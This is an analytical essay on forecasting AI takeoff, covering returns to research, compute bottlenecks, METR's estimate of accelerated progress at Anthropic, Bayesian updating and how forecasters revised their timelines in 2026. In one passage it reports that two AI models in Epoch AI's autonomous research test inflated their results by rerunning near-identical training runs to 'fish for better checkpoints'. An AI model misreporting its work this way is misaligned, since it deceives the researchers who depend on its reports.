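Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large set of tests appeared under two measures, neither of which gave partial credit. Under such scoring, a steady gain in accuracy can look like a jump, as it can with freelance projects that fail if any step goes wrong. When the researchers gave credit for nearly right answers, most of the sudden jumps they examined turned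 into steady improvement.

Some sudden changes in models' abilities are real. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that models abruptly acquire a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in a text, and that the loss curve has a small bump at the same point in training. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a certain level, even under measures that give partial credit.

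For takeoff, it matters whether many abilities would jump at the same time. If a thousand skills each appear suddenly but at different times, a broad measure of capability still rises smoothly. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete has risen smoothly so far. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) cites figures showing that this length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days counting only from 2023. He attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

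No scaling law predicted the change of pace. Over two years, the tasks become 13 times as long if the doubling time is 196 days, and 48 times as long if it is 131 days. Developers have also begun to spend far more computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and on letting models think for longer before they answer. The old scaling curves for text prediction don't cover either. Researchers now know a good deal about how more computing power improves results with a given method, but much less about how quickly the methods will improve.

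### How researchers estimate r

How fast methods improve depends on r, the returns to research effort. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period when both grew steadily.

Tadepalli's estimate shows how this works. The computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, which is 1.33 doublings of efficiency. The number of research staff has been growing nearly 2.4-fold a year, which is 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07. He compares this with estimates from other fields:

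| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Progress would accelerate if r is above 1, and only the last range lies entirely above it.

The main problem with these estimates is that computing power was growing too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that this probably makes r look too high. Suppose efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, so r appears to be 1.5. If one of those three doublings happened only because researchers had more computing power for experiments, the true figure is 1. The effects of staff and computing power are hard to separate in the data because both grew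 in the same years.

Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings big gains when developers use a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't. In a software intelligence explosion, the amount of hardware stays fixed, so researchers couldn't count on further gains that depend on increasing computing power.

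Chan and colleagues list other reasons why estimates of r might be wrong, some of which suggest an error in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat greater capability as equivalent to more researchers, although a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The measure of research effort is crude as well. Some estimates count everyone who has published a paper in the field, and they could be too high or too low if much of the field's progress came from ideas in neighbouring fields.

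Even if we knew r, we wouldn't know how fast a takeoff would be. Chan and colleagues use an r of about 1.4, an average from three areas of AI research, and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. In that calculation, doubling the research workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. That is surprisingly high, since people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. Under Forethought's median assumption, doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by only 1.23. If r stays the same and the first doubling of software still takes four and a half months, the tenfold speed-up takes about six years.

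### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

AI could supply almost unlimited research labour, but researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how well one can replace the other, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, a company minimising its costs uses σ percent more computing power per researcher.

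The table shows how research effort changes when AI multiplies labour and computing power stays the same. It uses the paper's formula and gives labour and computing power equal weight.

| Research labour | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

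If σ is 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double research effort, because they all have to wait for experiments. If σ is 2, they can make up for the shortage of experiments by designing them more carefully.

The r needed for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, even a very high r isn't enough, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since it would mean that human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI.

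One study estimated σ, a measure of how easily computing power and research labor can substitute for each other, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible.

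They then assumed that researchers learn only from experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models. Those models kept growing, so the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies didn't switch to more staff and fewer experiments. On this assumption, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

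So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an input. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power at most of the companies. They assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They say this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

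The first estimate isn't very stable either, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of computing power is calculated another way. The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line at 1, though it is too close to 1 to tell which side the true value is on.

An elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power just below 1 has very different implications from one near zero. With σ at 0.89 and equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 325-fold before the shortage of computing power prevented further gains. Progress would eventually have to slow, but a fast takeoff requires only a burst lasting a year or so.

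Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might find ways to extrapolate better from them. But small experiments might be poor predictors of what works in the largest models. A company could test this directly by checking how often its small experiments led it to the right method for a large training run.

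### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli objects to another assumption behind most estimates of r, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

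If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, because they still have to do the remaining tasks. Under his central assumption about how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, AI that can do half of the tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If it can do 90 percent of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

If only capability improves, the same computing power has to be spread over more and more tasks. The AI workforce then doesn't grow, so it can't offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

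Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, r is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli starts from the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Long tasks make up a predictable share of research work, and he calculates that each doubling of the length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still do. This gives a central estimate of 3.45, so capability seems to be improving fast enough, while efficiency is borderline.

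He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

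Tadepalli says that the 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, and those for efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it would not show the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were looking for. AI that is much better than people at choosing what to research could make an explosion more likely, but the model includes it only as a gain in efficiency. The model is useful for showing that researchers should measure efficiency.

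There is hardly any data on some other bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues point out that a large training run can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed a run of that length, at most four could fit into a year. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, but nobody knows by how much.

### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Until recently, all of this relied on history from before AI did much research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside look at what has happened since. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

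According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate.

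Readers can check only part of the case. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A forecaster would most like to see the analysis of bottlenecks, but he reports that Anthropic redacted that as well.

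A sceptic can explain the doubling without any feedback from AI. Anthropic's released models show a single jump at Mythos, a new and apparently larger class of model, and otherwise little sign of a faster pace. If the usual pace continued all year and one unusually large model added 11 months of progress, the year would contain 23 months' worth, or 1.9 times the usual amount, and the next year would be back to normal. Anthropic might also tune its models to the tests in its own index. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4.

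Mowshowitz replies that the single-step explanation fails because the models Anthropic uses internally and hasn't released continue the faster trend. Outsiders can't examine those models, so they have to take this part of the reply largely on trust. METR also suggests innocent explanations for the 1.4, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that it tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. The explanation from size is doubtful too, because a rough guess at the computing power behind Mythos is about what the long-term trend would predict. Another year of scores would help a great deal, since a single jump would lead to very different results from a lasting change of pace.

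Suppose the doubling is real and AI caused it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must then have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Capability comes from software and from computing power for training. If only software has sped up, it must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the pace overall.
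2. Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, labour must have grown by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about 10 times.

The second step assumes the middle column of the earlier table. If σ were 0.5 and labour and computing power had equal weights, no amount of labour could more than double research productivity, so AI could hardly have made software improve 2.5 times as fast. METR's finding is therefore some evidence that computing power isn't yet a severe bottleneck, but it is weak because a smaller weight on computing power would raise the limit on productivity, and part of the acceleration may have other causes.

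Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two AI models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Repeating it with each new model would show whether the gains are growing.

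### Can AI make a discovery by itself?

A company can double its pace while people still choose the ideas and check the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can do a whole project. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way to improve a language model after its main training, a problem that human researchers had recently solved. Each model could use 3,000 hours of processor time but not the internet. Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published method that neither model had seen.

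On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. Sol's method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Anthropic's Fable 5 came up with a method that did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, even though their working notes indicated that this would inflate the numbers. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A researcher would have had to check everything the models reported, which uses up some of the time AI is supposed to save.

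The SDPO paper was probably in newer models' training data, so the test could no longer show whether they would have come up with the idea themselves. They still didn't match SDPO's results. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method without identifying it as SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

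This is one project, and the models involved were already a generation old when the results came out. Other evidence suggests that the amount of work AI can do alone is rising quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If these figures are right, people still had to be closely involved in about three quarters of the work in August. In Tadepalli's model, a forecast of fast takeoff depends on how quickly that share shrinks and on whether the cost of running AI falls fast enough for AI to take over the work.

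## How should a forecast move as the ignorance shrinks?

A forecaster who expects to put the probability of a fast takeoff at 20 percent next year already has a reason to put it at 20 percent today. This applies whether the forecaster expects the probability to fall, because it seemed high only while nobody knew how intelligence works, or to rise, because AI has beaten one forecast after another.

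### The average update is zero

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's current credence equals the average of the credences she might hold after seeing a piece of evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Yudkowsky calls this conservation of expected evidence.

In an invented example, a forecaster has three hypotheses about intelligence and will update them based on whether most AI progress over the next two years comes from dozens of small, unrelated improvements.

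| Hypothesis | Credence | Chance of fast takeoff | Chance of the finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple core: one method does most of the work | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| Many parts | 0.5 | 10% | 60% |
| Catch-all: something else | 0.3 | 50% | 40% |

Her forecast of a fast takeoff starts at

0.2 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%.

She gives the finding itself a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 46 percent. If it turns up, her credences become 9 percent for a simple core, 65 percent for many parts and 26 percent for the catch-all, and her forecast falls to 26.5 percent. If it doesn't turn up, her forecast rises to 44.1 percent. The average, 0.46 × 26.5 + 0.54 × 44.1, is 36 percent again. (This assumes that the finding affects her forecast only by changing her credences in the three hypotheses.)

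The rule applies to her average future forecast, so she can still think one direction is more likely than the other. Here a rise is slightly more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger. If she could learn which hypothesis was right, she would have a 50 percent chance of dropping to 10 percent and a 20 percent chance of ending up at 80 percent. Learning the mechanism will therefore probably lower her forecast, but she can't lower it in advance because she might end up at 80.

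Her uncertainty should shrink on average. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.230 at 36 percent. It would fall to 0.195 after the finding and rise to 0.247 without it, for an average of 0.223. So she could learn something and still be less sure than before. Learning which hypothesis was right would bring the average down only to 0.152, because she still wouldn't know whether takeoff would be fast.

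### The hypothesis nobody has written down

The catch-all is the weakest part of this calculation. The forecaster can work out roughly what a simple core would imply, but the catch-all covers theories that nobody has thought of yet. Its credence, its chance of a fast takeoff and its chance of producing the finding are all guesses. Keeping its credence at 0.3 and changing the other two gives very different results:

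| Catch-all's chance of fast takeoff | Catch-all's chance of the finding | Forecast before | Forecast after the finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40% | 24% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 36% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 36% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 48% | 50% |

In the last row, the same finding raises the forecast.

Philosophers of science have worried about this since at least 1970, when Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all hypothesis and doubted that anyone could give it a definite probability. Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that estimating how well the catch-all predicts a piece of evidence would require predicting the future history of science, so he proposed comparing only the theories people already have. In the example, the finding raises the odds of many parts against a simple core from 2.5 to 1 to 7.5 to 1, whatever one assumes about the catch-all. That comparison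 is much more secure than the 26.5 percent, but it isn't a forecast, because the chance of a fast takeoff depends on how much credence is left for everything else.

How large should the leftover be? In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly believed one theory without thinking of another that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that parts of the body shed particles that gathered in the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Critics reply that there are now far more scientists and that they search more thoroughly. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants make modern scientists more conservative.

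When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated takeoff in 2008, neither seems to have described a system that would gain broad abilities by learning to predict text. AI then advanced mainly by this route, which fell into both men's catch-all, the category for possibilities a forecaster hasn't listed.

Thinking of a new hypothesis can also move a forecast without any new evidence, and the rule about averages doesn't cover this. Suppose the forecaster thinks of a new kind of bottleneck and gives it half of the catch-all's 0.3 probability. If the chance of fast takeoff given that bottleneck is 5 percent, and she leaves the chance under the rest of the catch-all at 50 percent, her forecast drops from 36 to 29 percent. To keep it at 36, she would have to raise the chance under the rest of the catch-all to 95 percent. Few people would do that, which suggests that the original 50 percent wasn't an average over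 possibilities she had considered.

### A precedent from climate science

Climate scientists faced a similar problem when they estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide. In a simple model, sensitivity is

S = 1.2°C / (1 − f),

where f is the strength of feedbacks such as extra water vapour. If f is 0.65, S is 3.4°C. Lowering f by 0.15 gives 2.4°C and raising it by 0.15 gives 6°C, so an even-handed error in the feedback produces a lopsided error in the warming. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker drew attention to this in 2007 to explain why high sensitivities were so hard to exclude.

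If everyone agrees only that S lies between 1 and 20°C, a flat prior on S gives a 74 percent chance that it is above 6°C, while a flat prior on f gives 12 percent. In 2005 David Frame and colleagues showed that choices like this explained many of the differences between published ranges. They argued that the right prior depends on which quantity one wants to forecast. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves objected in 2011 that a flat prior on sensitivity isn't neutral. A flat prior over 0 to 20°C gives a 70 percent chance of more than 6°C before anyone looks at the data. When they used priors closer to what experts had believed beforehand, the fat upper tail disappeared, and sensitivity had only a 5 percent chance of exceeding about 4°C.

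More evidence eventually made the choice of prior matter less. Steven Sherwood and colleagues (2020) combined studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. In their main analysis, there was a 66 percent chance that climate sensitivity was between 2.6 and 3.9°C, and the top of the 90 percent range was 4.7°C. Under every alternative they tested, including a flat prior on sensitivity itself, the top of that range was at or below 5.7°C.

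Progress towards that range was slow and uneven. An American scientific panel estimated 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change raised the bottom of its likely range to 2°C in 2007, then lowered it back to 1.5°C in 2013 after considering new evidence.

The climate case shows that a prior that looks neutral can produce most of an alarming result, and that several independent kinds of evidence can reduce its influence. But climate scientists could check their estimates against many past warmings and coolings, while AI has never gone through a takeoff. Climate scientists also agree on much of the physics, whereas modellers of AI research still dispute which equation to use. Climate sensitivity changes little while people study it, but the returns to AI research may change as AI improves, and governments or companies could slow a takeoff in response to a forecast.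 Climate scientists took about forty years to narrow their range substantially, and even a slow takeoff could be over in less time.

### What moved forecasters in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to change their minds within two weeks. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

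Their forecasts moved a long way. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This is an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not have both. The whole group now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

This evidence was about speed. The group extended recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and the productivity gains its staff report, and most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It also reran its old model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by the right amount. The median date in those histories was February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026 made the date later, because the remaining histories were growing less steeply.

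Filtering simulations in this way is Bayes' rule carried out by computer, but it takes for granted that the model is right. An observation that the model thought very unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster trusted it 80 percent, and thought that such a speed-up had a 20 percent chance if the model was wrong. With the model giving 4 percent, her trust should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%.

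She now puts more than half of her credence on the catch-all, which the filtered simulations don't describe. Lifland and colleagues also use other methods alongside the model. They tried to find out why its forecast was off but reached no strong conclusion, so they now know more about how fast AI is improving but perhaps less about why.

The same group had recently seen evidence pointing the other way. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, though it was not their median. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, too long to count as fast. A long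 series of revisions in one direction would be more worrying than this back-and-forth, because the forecaster should have seen the later ones coming.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains, roughly, that people changed their forecasts too much in response to news they should have expected. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their rapid progress, and Mowshowitz asked, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" Suppose a forecaster was 80 percent sure that METR would confirm the companies' account, and would put a fast takeoff at 30 percent if it did and 10 percent if it didn't. Her forecast before the report should have been 26 percent, so a confirmation should have raised it by only four points. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent and worries that some people are now overreacting. His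 argument is weaker against people who had good reason to distrust the companies, since they had more to learn from an outside check.

Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, also moved its date for superintelligence. In reply to a reader, Sentinel explained that its five forecasters had given median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the middle date was 2031. In November the group's date moved to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article about AI speeding up research. If the same five people took part, at least three of them must have moved their own medians earlier by two years or more, though the other two might not have moved at all.

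### Christiano then and now

Paul Christiano's change of view is the most striking, because he was the best-known gradualist. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

He had earlier given a fast takeoff about one chance in three, but the two figures answer different questions. The old one was about how quickly the economy would change once AI began to transform it, and the new one is about a date. They are connected, though. If superintelligence arrived next year and world output then doubled within a year, that would be a fast takeoff by his old definition, because no four-year doubling would have come first. (The world economy grows at about 3 percent a year, and doubling in four years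 takes about 19 percent.)

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board member cited METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. In one of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he considers machine learning research messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power, but also thinks it gets much more money and attention.

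The surge in mathematics shows that AI can go quickly from helping a little to surpassing years of human work in one field. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because a computer can check a proof without running a large experiment. Whether AI research resembles mathematics in this respect depends partly on how progress in the field happens, which we can't learn by counting solved math problems.

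Christiano also told the audience that there was "really no evidence" that progress would slow in the next four years. This argument from missing evidence depends on whether signs of a slowdown would be visible by now. Signs of a shortage of chips or money next year probably would be visible, but signs of one in 2030 might not be, so the argument supports his one-year forecast better than his four-year one.

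Christiano's picture of how takeoff works seems to have changed less than his predicted dates. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the picture is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

Other people then changed their forecasts partly because he had changed his. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that recent events had already been shortening his forecasts and that the interview added to this. Deferring to a well-informed expert is sensible, but Christiano and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR. Suppose METR's finding is 2.25 times as probable if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. A forecaster who gave an explosion a 10 percent chance should then raise it to 20 percent. If she counts the finding three times, once each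 from METR, the AI Futures Project and Christiano, she ends up at 56 percent.

### Those who stayed lower

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. In their discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said the evidence didn't justify high credence in a feedback loop that continues for many orders of magnitude. His median date for full automation is 2040.

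Erdil's doubt is about mechanism. We would expect the pace at one company to double early in an explosion, but that could also happen early in a fizzle. Suppose the doubling had a 90 percent chance of occurring in an explosion and a 40 percent chance in a fizzle, which gives the same ratio of 2.25. Someone who started at 10 percent would now be at 20, and someone who started at 35 percent would be at 55. Erdil and Kokotajlo could therefore agree on what METR's finding means and still disagree about as much as they do now. Evidence about whether returns hold up after several further doublings would do more to bring their forecasts closer.

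Some views depend even less on how fast models improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades, largely because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that anyone drawn to their view by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an unexpectedly good model isn't much evidence against it. A change in how quickly hospitals, courts and factories adopt AI for work that people do now would be stronger evidence.

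A larger panel has moved only modestly. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes repeated surveys of the same forecasters. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, but this was the date by which most panellists would agree that it existed as a commercial product, which could be some time after a company had built it.

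### Were past forecasts too slow or too narrow?

Anyone deciding how far to move a forecast can also look at how earlier ones turned out. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the speed of progress the most, followed by AI experts, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Things the leaders said would happen in six months mostly took six to eighteen months.

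Todd had made formal forecasts of his own in August 2025:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by end of 2026 | On track, after passing 3 hours in April |
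| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025, possibly on track |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July |

By his count, three forecasts were inside his intervals and two were outside, both much too slow. Five forecasts are too few to show that his intervals were too narrow. If they were well-calibrated 80 percent intervals and the questions were independent, he would still have had a 26 percent chance of missing at least two.

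The case that forecasts were too slow is stronger because other people made the same mistake. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, but by his account AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, against an actual 40.7, though its median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

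Simply widening the forecasts would have been a poor remedy. If Todd had stretched his FrontierMath interval to reach 94 percent and kept it centred on 32 percent, measured in odds, it would also have reached down to 1.4 percent. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24 percent, so much of the added range would have covered scores AI had already passed. He needed a higher centre, or an interval that stretched mainly upwards.

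Todd's explanation of his errors suggests that his forecasts were both too slow and too narrow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one. He often forecast something halfway between, which was too slow because the faster trend continued. If he gave each trend a 50 percent chance, his forecast should have had two peaks, one on each trend. A single narrow forecast in the middle puts most of the probability on an outcome that neither trend leads to.

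He also underestimated how much scores would rise on a steady trend, since going from 2 to 4 percent is a similar step to going from 10 to 20. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate. Someone who has already made such a correction shouldn't add another just because the older forecasts were slow.

The record also mixes several kinds of forecast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The main surprise has been progress on tests of ability, but a steady trend that is faster than expected mostly brings human-level AI closer. A much faster takeoff would usually require progress to keep speeding up, and Todd says he gave too little weight to further acceleration as well.
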